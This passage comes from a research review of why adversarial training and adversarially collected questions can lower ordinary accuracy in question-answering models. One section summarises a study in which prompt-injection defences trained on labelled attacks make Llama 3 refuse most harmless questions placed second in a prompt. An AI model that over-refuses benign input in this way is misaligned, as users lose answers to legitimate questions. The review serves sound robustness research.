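A defender of the pattern explanation can reply that AddSentDiverse has its own patterns, since every distractor is still a reworded question with a fake answer in the expected slot. *Look to the Right* (2022) reports that models also exploit the answer's position relative to words that the passage shares with the question, and that they do worse on relative positions missing from the training data. Placing distractors randomly in the passage doesn't remove a pattern inside the sentence. A model might learn to avoid answers in any sentence that resembles the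 question. In SQuAD such sentences usually contain the real answer, so this habit could be more harmful than avoiding last sentences.

This version of the explanation is possible, but Wang and Bansal's own results pose a difficulty for it. When they kept the same kind of training data and gave the model extra information about synonyms and antonyms from WordNet, the loss of ordinary accuracy almost disappeared. The pattern was therefore not enough to cause the loss by itself. At most, it reduced ordinary accuracy when the model lacked a better way to tell a distractor from an answer.

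### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues designed inoculation by fine-tuning to find out why a model fails on an attack. (A later variant, cartographic inoculation, selects the attacked examples more carefully.) They take a model already trained on the original dataset and continue training it on a small number of attacked examples, until its score on ordinary development questions has stopped improving for five epochs. Then they test it on ordinary and attacked questions. They distinguish three outcomes:

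- The model recovers on the attacked questions and keeps its ordinary accuracy. This suggests that the original dataset lacked variety and that a few examples were enough to make up for it.
- Neither score changes, which suggests that this kind of model cannot handle the attack.
- Ordinary accuracy falls. The attacked examples then conflict with the originals in some way, perhaps because they contain a pattern that does not hold in the original data.

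All three occurred in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One attack adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence, because models tend to treat negation words as a sign of contradiction. After training on only 100 examples of this attack, a neural network called ESIM recovered over 90% of the lost accuracy, and its ordinary accuracy stayed high. Training on misspelled sentences had little effect on accuracy for either misspelled or ordinary sentences.

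For sentences that require reasoning about numbers, 100 examples closed the gap, but ordinary accuracy fell substantially. ESIM probably did not learn arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules give the correct label for 82% of this test set. For instance, if the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than", the correct label is "neither" 95% of the time. A model that learned such rules would do well on the attack and badly on ordinary sentences containing the same phrases.

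SQuAD distractors led to the same outcome. Training on 400 attacked examples closed more than 60% of the gap between BiDAF's ordinary and adversarial scores but lowered ordinary accuracy by 7%. QANet, another neural network of the period, showed the same trend. Liu and colleagues think the models probably exploited the distractor's position, since it always came last.

Of the SQuAD experiments, this one best supports the idea that learning the pattern is a cause of the loss in ordinary accuracy. The continued training included no original examples, so $r$ was 1 and the last sentence never held an answer. The loss was about ten times Jia and Liang's, and roughly what one would expect if the model avoided last sentences entirely. But the match could be a coincidence, because a model that trains only on new examples can also lose accuracy by forgetting what it learned from the old ones. Liu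 and colleagues also did not move the distractor to test whether the protection depended on its position.

A more direct test would compare ordinary questions whose answers are in the last sentence with all other ordinary questions. If position causes the loss in accuracy, the loss should be concentrated in the first group. None of these SQuAD studies reports this comparison, although it would require no new training.

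### A direct comparison from prompt injection

Researchers have made a similar comparison for prompt injection, a newer problem in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a language model is processing. Developers often defend a model by training it on labelled attacks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested such defences on harmless prompts containing two exam questions, one after the other.

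Meta's language model Llama 3 correctly answered 68% of questions in first position and 62% of those in second on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. After training with a defence called StruQ, its accuracy fell to 60% and 5%, and it refused 6% of the questions in first position and 90% of those in second. The harm to ordinary accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on a question's position. Another defence, SecAlign, had a weaker effect on the same model, which refused 3.5% of questions in first position and 34% of those in second.

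Li and colleagues state a general condition for this kind of failure. Let $z$ be the label of a training prompt $x$, either "attack" or "harmless", and let $\phi(x)$ be a surface feature such as lateness in the prompt. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If

$$I(\phi(x); z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x); z),$$

then the surface feature is a much better guide to the label than the intent of the text, and training can succeed by relying on it. Li and colleagues suggest adding harmless examples that look like attacks, which would weaken the link between $\phi$ and $z$. Adversarial augmentation on SQuAD already does some of this, because many of the original passages have a real answer in the last sentence. That may be why its losses are so much smaller.

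### Unseen attacks on SQuAD

AddSentMod and AddSentPrepend are close relatives of AddSent. Attacks of a different kind are a harder test, because a model that has learned only the pattern of its training attack should gain nothing against them. Maharana and Bansal ran this test on RoBERTa-base with SQuAD 2.0. They trained one model on the original data plus an AddSentDiverse version of each example. For another, they divided the attacked examples equally among AddSentDiverse, PerturbQuestion and PerturbAnswer. These are the F1 scores on the attacks:

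| Attack | No adversarial training | AddSentDiverse alone | AddSentDiverse and both rephrasing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddKSentDiverse | 45.31 | 76.52 | 76.14 |
| PerturbAnswer | 71.97 | 77.28 | in training |
| PerturbQuestion | 43.67 | 45.23 | in training |
| AddAnswerPosition | 68.91 | not reported | 80.87 |
| InvalidateAnswer | 77.75 | 70.91 | 71.62 |

The largest gain, on AddKSentDiverse, is the least informative because that attack is hardly unseen: it inserts two AddSentDiverse sentences instead of one. The 5.3-point gain on PerturbAnswer is more informative. That attack rewrites the sentence containing the answer and adds no distractor, so learning to reject distractors could not have produced the gain directly. The gain on PerturbQuestion is small enough that it may be noise.

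The distractor in AddAnswerPosition contains the correct answer, so a model cannot succeed by rejecting suspicious names and has to find the sentence that supports the answer. The model trained on three other attacks scored 80.87 on this attack, slightly higher than the 80.16 of the model trained on all six.

Performance on InvalidateAnswer dropped instead. Maharana and Bansal conclude that a distractor misleads a model more easily when the original answer is gone. One reason may be that attacked training examples with an answer always contain both the real answer and the distractor. The model can succeed on these by choosing the better match, without learning to judge whether a match is good enough. InvalidateAnswer removes the better match. The drop is still somewhat surprising, because Maharana and Bansal also added AddSentDiverse sentences to unanswerable training questions, which should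 have helped the model learn to reject a distractor when there is no correct answer.

Some of the protection also carried over to different text. Maharana and Bansal trained a model only on SQuAD and attacked SQuAD examples, then tested it on attacked NewsQA passages. Adding the attacked examples to training raised F1 from 42.39 to 49.54 under AddSentDiverse, from 39.95 to 45.52 under PerturbAnswer, and from 35.08 to 43.63 under the two combined. It improved ordinary NewsQA scores by about two points at most, so most of the gain was in robustness. The protection therefore did not come from memorising names or phrases in Wikipedia passages, though the model had seen these kinds of attack in training.

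### Four attacks on multiple-choice questions

Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, made a fuller comparison with RACE, a dataset of reading questions from examinations. Each question has four options, so the score is simply the percentage of questions answered correctly. Their benchmark, AdvRACE, has four attacks:

- **AddSent** inserts two sentences at random places in the passage, each made of an altered question and one of the wrong options.
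- **CharSwap** swaps neighbouring letters in important words, for example turning "persuade" into "perusade".
- **Distractor Extraction** replaces the wrong options with phrases from the passage.
- **Distractor Generation** replaces them with options written by a neural network.

They trained RoBERTa-large on the original data plus attacked versions of a quarter of the examples, using one attack at a time. They trained another model on all four attacks together, with a quarter of the examples for each.

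| Training data | Ordinary | AddSent | CharSwap | Extraction | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original alone | 83.7 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 48.8 | 68.9 |
| Plus AddSent | 82.1 | 88.0 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 66.6 |
| Plus CharSwap | 81.5 | 57.8 | 74.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| Plus Extraction | 80.0 | 76.2 | 66.4 | 89.4 | 73.3 |
| Plus Generation | 81.1 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 86.5 |
| Plus all four | 81.0 | 88.0 | 75.4 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

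Training on one attack usually lowered accuracy on the others. Accuracy fell in eight of the twelve pairings of a training attack with a different test attack. After AddSent training, the drops were between 1.8 and 2.3 points, close to the 1.6 points lost on ordinary questions, so they may be the same loss appearing on altered text.

Training on Extraction carried over best to other attacks but lowered ordinary accuracy the most, the opposite of what we would expect if narrow learning caused the ordinary loss. It raised accuracy by 13.9 points against AddSent and 4.4 against Generation, the best transfer of the four, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.7 points. Training on all four attacks protected against all of them and still lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.7 points. With only five adversarially trained models, this isn't strong evidence, but it agrees with Wang and Bansal's finding that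 broader protection did not reduce the ordinary loss.

### Protection by avoidance

Some of the adversarial scores in AdvRACE are suspiciously high. After AddSent training, RoBERTa answered 88.0% of the attacked questions correctly but only 82.1% of the ordinary ones. Misleading sentences should not make a question easier, unless they help the model eliminate options.

Si and colleagues tested this by inserting a helpful sentence that looks like an attack. In one RACE passage, a man named Everett tries to persuade a town councillor, Mr. Hanson, to fund a skateboard park. AddSent inserts the sentence "Zimmerman was trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison to build an art centre for children", which ends with one of the wrong options. The diagnostic test instead inserts the unaltered question completed with the correct answer.

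The model without adversarial training scored 95.8% on this test, the one trained on AddSent 19.7%, and the one trained on all four attacks 11.3%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the adversarially trained models were avoiding the correct option because it appeared in a question-like sentence. This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn the pattern of an attack as a rule and apply that rule where it is wrong.

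The rule lowered accuracy only slightly on ordinary RACE questions because their correct answers seldom appear word for word in the passage. In SQuAD, every answer is a span of the passage and often lies in a sentence that resembles the question. A model trained on SQuAD with the original examples included could not follow such a rule so strictly without making many training errors. The diagnostic result shows that the mechanism exists, but it could lower accuracy much more or much less on SQuAD than on RACE.

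A model can evidently also recognise many of the replacement options by their form. When Si and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on the options without the passage or question, it scored 39.8% on the original options, 73.8% on data with extracted distractors and 83.7% on data with generated ones.

Si and colleagues suggest that Extraction training helped against AddSent by making the model rely less on text matching. But the model could also resist AddSent by rejecting any option that appears word for word in the passage. This rule would work against both attacks, because Extraction takes its wrong options from the passage and AddSent inserts wrong options into it. Success against an unseen attack is therefore weaker evidence of better reading than it seems, unless that attack shares no exploitable pattern with the one used in training.

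### Defences against altered questions

Welbl and colleagues found broader protection with training examples that alter the question but not the passage. They tested two defences for BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0 against their attack, which swaps names, dates and other entities in the question. One defence trains on randomly altered questions, and the other searches for alterations that fool the current model. Both train the model to abstain when the question has been altered.

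With the largest search Welbl and colleagues tried, the attack succeeded on 54.7% of questions for the undefended model, 28.3% after training on searched alterations and 18.9% after training on random ones. They then repeated the attack with entities that had not appeared in the training alterations. The success rates were 51.7%, 23.8% and 20.7% respectively, so the defences did not depend on memorised names. Results on NewsQA were similar. The repeated attack was new only in a limited way, comparable to AddSentMod's new list of fake answers, because it still worked by swapping entities.

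Distractors are a more demanding test, because these models had never trained on them. Training on random alterations raised BERT-large from 66.0 to 70.3 F1 under AddSent and from 74.9 to 76.5 under AddOneSent. These gains are much smaller than the 35 points that direct training on AddSent gave BiDAF, but a memorised distractor pattern cannot explain them. Extra abstention cannot explain them either, because every question in these two test sets has an answer and abstaining scores zero.

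Another experiment suggests that the models had learned to use more of the question. Welbl and colleagues took passages with only one expression of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question, so that a model could answer without reading the rest of the question. They trained BERT-base on these and tested it on passages with several candidates. Adding altered questions to the training data raised F1 from 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers, from 58.2 to 65.6 for dates and from 63.1 to 66.6 for people. Without the mismatch between training and test passages, the scores were around 80, so much of the model's reliance on the shortcut remained.

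These defences did not lower overall scores on ordinary questions, but they could make a model worse on answerable questions and better on unanswerable ones. After training on random alterations, BERT-large still scored 76.5 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, but its score on answerable questions fell 4.9 points, from 77.1 to 72.2, while its score on unanswerable ones rose 4.7 points. Every altered question in training was labelled "no answer", and the model seems to have applied that label too widely. On NewsQA, the same defence slightly raised BERT-base's scores on both kinds of question, so the side effect is not inevitable.

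## Second explanation: adversarial questions are a different kind of question

When people write questions to trip up a model, there is no template for the model to learn, because the wording varies and the answer can be anywhere in the passage. Training on such questions may still lower ordinary accuracy, because the questions a model gets wrong include too many of some types and too few of others to represent the questions people ordinarily ask.

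Suppose that type $t$ makes up a share $p_t$ of the questions people write, and that the model gets a share $e_t$ of that type wrong. If the training set keeps only the questions that the model got wrong, type $t$ makes up

$$\frac{p_t\,e_t}{\sum_s p_s\,e_s}$$

of the set, where the sum runs over all the types. For example, let half the questions ask for dates and half for reasons, and let the model miss 10% of the dates and 40% of the reasons. Dates then make up only 20% of the training set, although they are still half of the ordinary test. This can happen even if every label is correct. The writers may add to the imbalance, because they notice which questions defeat the model and write more of them.

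### Writing questions against a model

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, had crowdworkers write questions on SQuAD passages with a model in the loop. The worker highlighted the answer to each question, and a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 then answered the same question. If the model's answer had an F1 above 40% against the worker's, the model won and the worker had to try again. Otherwise the question went into the dataset. Because the threshold is low, a model still wins if it answers "New York City" when the worker marked only "New York".

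They did this separately with BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 F1 on SQuAD. Workers beat the three models 59.4%, 47.1% and 44.0% of the time. Each resulting dataset has 10,000 training questions and another 2,000 for validation and testing.

Bartolo and colleagues then trained new copies of the models on each dataset alone and tested them on ordinary SQuAD questions. For comparison, they also trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages, so neither the amount of data nor the choice of passages can explain the differences in F1:

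| Training questions | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 54.3 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 20.9 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Written against BERT | 19.8 | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 20.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 |

The two pretrained models lost only two or three points on SQuAD when trained on questions written against BiDAF, but about eleven when trained on those written against RoBERTa. Questions written against stronger models were less useful as preparation for SQuAD. BiDAF lost more than 33 points with every adversarial set. Even after training on 10,000 questions written against BiDAF, it scored only 11.6 F1 on new ones, so it seems to have learned very little from any adversarial questions.

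### How the questions differ

The adversarial questions share less wording with their passages than SQuAD's do, which probably matters for accuracy. Bartolo and colleagues inspected 100 questions from each dataset. The passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions, compared with 8% of those written against BiDAF. The longest run of words shared by question and passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and between 2.0 and 2.2 in the adversarial sets. Training only on the adversarial questions therefore gives a model few examples from which to learn the word matching that often works on SQuAD.

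The sets also differ from one another. Comparisons (such as which of two things is larger) made up 11% of the questions written against BiDAF but only 1% and 3% of those written against BERT and RoBERTa. They made up 60% of the sample from DROP, another dataset whose writers worked against a model. RoBERTa scored 55.4 F1 on DROP after training on the BiDAF set, and 52.6 and 51.2 after training on the other two. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that the comparison questions explain the higher score. They may be right, but the BiDAF set also gave RoBERTa the best scores of the three on SQuAD and Natural Questions, where comparisons are rare, so it may just be easier to learn from.

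Selection favours mistakes as well as hard types of question. If a worker marks the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly is counted as wrong, and the bad question enters the dataset. Bartolo and colleagues gave each validation and test question to three more people and counted it as answerable if at least one of them gave a matching answer. The rates were 88.0%, 85.4% and 82.6% for the questions written against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the failures from the validation and test sets but did not run this check on the training questions. These rates fall in the same order as the SQuAD scores, so bad questions may account for part of the growing loss, but probably not all of it, because the answerability rates differ by only about five points while RoBERTa's SQuAD scores differ by eight.

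Chance also affects which questions count as adversarial. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same SQuAD data with a different random seed, it gave exactly the right answer to 19.7% of the validation questions that the original model had failed. The questions it got right had exposed a weakness of one training run and were not reliably hard for BERT.

### A randomised comparison

Different workers wrote the adversarial questions, years after SQuAD and under different instructions. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed these differences by assigning workers to groups at random. One group tried to fool BERT-large, another ELECTRA-large, and a third wrote questions without a model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five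 questions per passage for the same base pay. The first two groups also earned 15 cents for every question that fooled the model. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions.

Both models had been trained on 23,100 examples from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. The ordinary test used held-out examples from the same source.

Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of equal size. For each passage where at least one question had fooled BERT, they counted the number of such questions, $k$.

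- The fooling set contains those $k$ questions.
- The attempted set contains $k$ questions chosen at random from the five that the same group wrote for the passage, whether or not they fooled BERT.
- The standard set contains $k$ questions chosen at random from the group that had no model.

Each set has 11,330 training questions, with the same number per passage. The attempted set is the most useful because it separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that succeed. They built three more sets in the same way for ELECTRA, with 14,556 questions each. They then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on every set, both alone and together with the original 23,100 examples, and repeated each experiment ten times.

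The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores with the sets based on BERT. The second column of scores covers the questions that Bartolo's workers wrote against RoBERTa. The last column averages the scores over the twelve datasets of MRQA, a 2019 shared task that put many question-answering datasets into one format.

| Training data | Ordinary questions | Written against RoBERTa | Average of 12 MRQA datasets |
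|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 80.5 | 25.0 | 59.1 |
| Fooling set only | 55.1 | 32.2 | 51.0 |
| Attempted set only | 64.9 | 31.6 | 55.6 |
| Standard set only | 62.8 | 23.4 | 57.5 |
| Original plus fooling | 80.0 | 36.4 | 55.8 |
| Original plus attempted | 80.3 | 35.2 | 60.3 |
| Original plus standard | 80.4 | 27.6 | 61.4 |

On ordinary questions, RoBERTa scored 7.7 points lower after training on the fooling set alone than after training on the standard set alone. This gap is the fair measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial collection. The rest of the drop from 80.5 has other causes. When Kaushik and colleagues cut the original examples down to about 11,300, RoBERTa still scored 78.5, almost 16 points higher than it did after training on the same number of standard-set examples. Questions that crowdworkers write while looking at a passage are evidently very different from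 search queries, with or without a model in the loop.

Trying to fool the model did not lower RoBERTa's score, which was 64.9 with the attempted set, slightly higher than with the standard set. Its score fell only with the fooling set, which kept only the questions that succeeded. BERT and ELECTRA show nearly the same pattern. BERT scored 62.3 with the standard set, 60.6 with the attempted set and 47.9 with the fooling set; ELECTRA scored 69.5, 67.5 and 56.6. The attempted set also protected RoBERTa against adversarial questions almost as well as the fooling set did, so someone who has paid for adversarial questions should probably keep the ones that failed to fool the model.

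### Question types or mistakes?

Kaushik and colleagues also counted question words in the validation sets, which have 1,130 questions each. Questions beginning with "when" fell from 148 in the standard set to 103 in the attempted set and 50 in the fooling set. "Who" questions fell from 220 to 182 to 159, while "what" questions rose from 416 to 492 to 587. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so workers learned to avoid asking about them, and keeping only the questions that fooled BERT then removed many of those that remained.

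These counts confirm that the mixture of questions changes, but they don't match the accuracy figures very well. About half of the change in question words was already present in the attempted set, which lowered accuracy little or not at all. Either the question types that affect accuracy are finer than question words, or the selection step introduced some other difference into the fooling set.

The fooling questions may differ partly because more of them contain mistakes. They make up about 27% of the 50,000 questions that the BERT group wrote. If 5% of the 50,000 had a wrong answer marked, and BERT was counted as failing on all of those, they would be about 18% of the fooling set. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions and threw out all the work of anyone whose questions failed this check too often, but an error rate of a few per cent could remain.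 One of their published examples from the fooling set, "Where will the workers of the INX come from?", is a good hard question, because the reader has to connect "workers" with a mention of staff from the Bombay Stock Exchange. Another, "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", is doubtful because it asks two things at once, and it's unclear which single span should count as the answer.

The size of the loss also depends on the model in the loop. With the sets based on ELECTRA, RoBERTa scored 67.5 on ordinary questions after training on the fooling set and 68.8 after training on the standard set, a gap of 1.3 points compared with 7.7 for BERT. This is surprising, since ELECTRA was only slightly better than BERT at the original task. Question types explain only part of why the gap was smaller. The share of "what" questions rose by 7 percentage points between the standard and fooling sets,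 compared with 15 for BERT, but the share of date questions fell almost as steeply as it had with BERT.

### Replacing ordinary questions or adding to them

Most of the loss disappears when the adversarial questions are added to the original data instead of replacing it. RoBERTa scored 80.0 when trained on the original examples plus the fooling set, and 80.4 when trained on the original examples plus the standard set. The gap between the two was 0 to 0.7 points across both models in the loop and all three trained models.

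Bartolo and colleagues found the same when they added each of their datasets to all of SQuAD. On ordinary SQuAD questions, RoBERTa's F1 rose from 86.3 to between 86.5 and 86.7, and BERT's rose from 86.9 to 87.1 or 87.2, while BiDAF's fell from 70.1 to between 69.4 and 69.7. Adding the questions written against RoBERTa raised RoBERTa's score on new questions of that kind from 26.7 to 45.9.

Adding adversarial questions should be safer than replacing ordinary ones, partly because the original examples dilute the change in question types, just as they dilute a change in answer positions. Adversarial questions were only about 10% of the combined data with Bartolo's datasets and 33% with Kaushik's BERT sets, so the mixture stayed fairly close to the original. More importantly, the number of ordinary examples did not fall. If a model can distinguish the question types and has enough examples of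 each, it can learn the new ones without getting worse at the old ones. Replacement removes ordinary examples, as does the final training stage of inoculation by fine-tuning.

This limits how much the explanation can account for. Adversarial augmentation also keeps the original examples, and in the best evidence on human-written questions, the resulting loss is well under a point. Maharana and Bansal's RoBERTa lost 2.3 points on SQuAD 2.0. Attacked examples made up half of their training set, a larger share than in either of these studies, which might explain some of the difference. But most of their attacks left the question unchanged, so the mixture of question types barely changed. The explanation covers distractors only if a passage with a planted sentence counts as a different kind of example. That is plausible, but these studies of human-written questions don't test it.

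### Accuracy on other datasets

RoBERTa still lost accuracy on some datasets when its training included the original data. Adding the fooling set based on BERT lowered its score on ordinary questions by half a point and its MRQA average by 3.3 points, from 59.1 to 55.8. Adding the standard set instead raised the average to 61.4. RoBERTa scored higher with the standard set than with the fooling set on ten of the twelve datasets, and on eleven when it trained without the original examples.

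After the fooling set was added, F1 fell from 49.3 to 35.3 on SearchQA, which uses quiz-show clues, and from 59.6 to 48.6 on TriviaQA, but rose from 48.1 to 54.7 on DROP. Adding the standard set instead raised the DROP score almost as much, to 53.8, so less than a point of the gain came from the adversarial writing, even though DROP's questions are adversarial too.

BERT did even worse. When trained on one set alone, it scored significantly higher with the standard set than with the fooling set on nine of the twelve datasets. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that adversarial collection mainly helps on other adversarial questions and tends to hurt elsewhere. Their results with ELECTRA were less negative, since adding the fooling set based on it raised RoBERTa's MRQA average from 59.1 to 61.2, but the matching standard set raised the average more, to about 63.2.

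The effect of adversarial questions on performance on other datasets can be measured against adding nothing or against adding the same number of standard questions. In Kaushik's experiment, whether adversarial questions helped compared with adding nothing depended on the model in the loop, but standard questions had the better average with both models.

### Synthetic adversarial questions

Better results on MRQA came from *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), a follow-up to *Beat the AI*. The researchers used the 30,000 human-written training questions from that project to generate hundreds of thousands more. Their pipeline has four steps:

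1. It takes passages from SQuAD, and in a larger version also from other Wikipedia articles.
2. A RoBERTa model marks the spans in each passage that could be answers to a question.
3. BART, a model that generates text, writes a question for each span. It learned to do so from 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions and the 30,000 adversarial ones.
4. Six question-answering models try each question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. If they don't, but at least two agree on some answer, that answer becomes the new label. The pipeline discards the rest.

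Training RoBERTa first on 314,811 of these questions and then on the human-written data (SQuAD and adversarial together) improved its scores on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets, compared with training on the human-written data alone. In a randomised test with new crowdworkers, the extra training also cut the share of questions that fooled the model from 17.6% to 8.8%.

The fourth step is probably one reason why the result differs from Kaushik's. It corrects many wrong labels and discards the questions on which no two models agree, which likely include the most confusing ones. Both changes undo some of what selection does to a fooling set. A model trained on the synthetic questions alone scored 82.6 F1 on SQuAD before this step and 87.0 after it, although the number of questions fell only from 566,730 to 528,694. Its score on the questions written against RoBERTa rose from 32.8 to 44.6. The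 step therefore helped on both ordinary and adversarial questions, which suggests that bad labels are a serious part of the problem with adversarial data.

The generator also did better when trained on both adversarial and ordinary examples. RoBERTa scored 84.7 F1 on SQuAD when it trained on questions from this mixed generator, 82.6 when the generator had been trained only on ordinary examples, and 80.1 when it had been trained only on adversarial ones. In samples of 30 questions, 93.3% of the mixed generator's questions were valid, compared with 76.7% for the adversarial-only generator.

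The two studies also started from different data, Natural Questions for Kaushik's models and SQuAD for these. Even without synthetic questions, adding the 30,000 human-written adversarial questions to SQuAD raised RoBERTa's average F1 on six of the MRQA datasets from 60.9 to 64.2. About half of that gain came from Natural Questions, where the score rose from 58.5 to 68.7. SQuAD lacks many of the kinds of question that adversarial writers produce, so models trained on it may have had more to gain from them.

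The MRQA comparison also has no control with the same number of ordinary synthetic questions, so we can't tell whether the adversarial content was responsible. Some of the baselines look weak. RoBERTa's score on the MRQA version of SQuAD rose from 90.2 to 94.3, but Bartolo and colleagues had already reached 93.6 on SQuAD in 2020 without adversarial data.

### More rounds and harder data

Kaushik's workers wrote questions against a fixed model, with only about three training questions per passage. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that adversarial data needs more time to show a benefit. They studied natural language inference, using only ten paragraphs and twenty rounds of collection with 550 new examples in each. One group of writers worked without a model, another wrote against a fixed RoBERTa, and a third wrote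 against a RoBERTa that was retrained after every round on all the data collected so far.

On a test set that experts wrote without a model, models trained on the standard data were the most accurate for the first four rounds, but their accuracy then levelled off. By the twentieth round, the model trained on data from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data. That group's examples were also more varied and contained fewer shortcuts. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of diverse, difficult examples is hard to learn from, while a large one covers more of the task. On other datasets, all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy. Each paragraph had about 700 training examples by the end, far more than most datasets could provide.

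Recent studies of large language models have looked at the related question of whether to train on easy or hard examples. They select examples from existing datasets by difficulty and don't ask people to write new attacks, and most of their tests are in mathematics, science and reasoning. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the examples in six datasets by how thousands of models had performed on them, then split each dataset into ten levels. Training on one level helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap in difficulty grew. Sometimes the trained model did worse than it had with no training. This fits the idea that hard examples are poor preparation for ordinary ones, but easy examples were also poor preparation for hard ones.

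In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) found the opposite with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem repeatedly and is rewarded for success. Training on the hardest 10% of examples gave the largest gains, up to 47%, and the best results on a new mathematics test. Their explanation is specific to this kind of training, where a model learns nothing from a problem it always solves because every attempt earns the same reward. That limitation does not apply to adversarial augmentation, where the model learns from supplied answers.

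When models are trained on supplied answers, the amount of data seems to determine whether hard examples help or hurt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained language models on mathematics problems and measured difficulty by the length of the worked solution. Removing the hardest tenth of the examples improved accuracy when the training set was small and reduced it when the set was large, much like the crossover that Wallace found. In another experiment, on artificial arithmetic problems, models trained on too few very hard examples got worse at every level of difficulty, including the easy problems they could already solve.

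## Third explanation: correct extra examples can mislead when data is limited

Ordinary accuracy can fall even when every added example is correct and a perfect rule exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved this for a simple kind of model in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. On their account, the extra examples rule out some wrong rules without settling which rule is right, and the model may then learn a worse one than before. More ordinary data should therefore reduce the drop in accuracy. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics and experiments on images, and nobody seems to have tested the idea directly in question answering.

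### A trade-off that unlimited data would not remove

An older paper, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), constructs a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it trains on.

The label $y$ in this task is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input, $x_1$, matches the label 95% of the time. There are also $d$ weak inputs, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. A single weak input barely predicts the label, but with 10,000 of them and $\eta = 0.03$, their average has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time.

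Suppose an attacker can shift every input by $2\eta$, which is 0.06 here. This hardly changes $x_1$, but it makes the weak inputs look as if they came from the opposite label. A classifier that relies on their average then fails almost every time. A classifier that relies only on $x_1$ scores 95% with or without the attack, so it gives up more than four points of ordinary accuracy to be robust.

Tsipras and colleagues prove a general limit. If $p$ is the probability that $x_1$ matches the label, any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ has accuracy under attack of at most

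$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ the limit is $19\delta$, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. The limit arises because an attacked input with a correct $x_1$ looks just like an ordinary input of the opposite label with a wrong $x_1$. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Inputs with a correct $x_1$ are 19 times as common as those with a wrong one, so each error on ordinary inputs allows at most 19 correct answers on attacked inputs.

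### People are both accurate and robust

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) object in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that the usual attacks on images don't change the right answer. A person sees the same thing before and after the attack, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist.

A network might still be too simple to represent such a classifier. Preetum Nakkiran made this argument in 2019 for a task where linear classifiers face a trade-off but more complex ones need not. Raghunathan and colleagues reply with results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After adversarial training, a network classified 100% of its training images correctly, with and without the attack, so it was flexible enough to fit both kinds. But on new, unaltered images it scored 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network trained ordinarily.

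The objection carries over to reading comprehension fairly well. Jia and Liang's human readers lost little accuracy to AddOneSent distractors, so reading can be both accurate and fairly robust. But Tsipras and colleagues anticipated the point about people, noting that they are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because models exploit brittle patterns that people ignore. A model that gives up those patterns would lose accuracy. This could apply to SQuAD too, where Bartolo and colleagues' RoBERTa-large scored slightly higher than Jia and Liang's human readers, although on a different sample of questions. Human performance therefore suggests that a robust model can read about as well as people do, but not that it can match the best ordinary accuracy.

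### A worked example with three inputs

Raghunathan and colleagues use linear regression to study why correct examples can lead a model away from a good rule that it is able to represent. In linear regression, a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With fewer training examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The minimum-norm estimator chooses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, so it leaves a weight at zero unless changing it helps fit the data. Large neural networks can also fit their training data in many ways, so this setup is a convenient but crude model of them.

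Take three inputs whose true weights are 1, 0 and 1. The training set has one example, (0, 0, 1), with target 1. The minimum-norm estimator gives the third input a weight of 1 and leaves the others at 0.

Now we add the example (1, 1, 0). Its correct target is also 1, so it could be an attacked version of the original that keeps the same answer. To fit it, the first two weights must add up to 1. The true weights, 1 and 0, would fit, but the estimator chooses 0.5 and 0.5 because their squares add up to 0.5 rather than 1.

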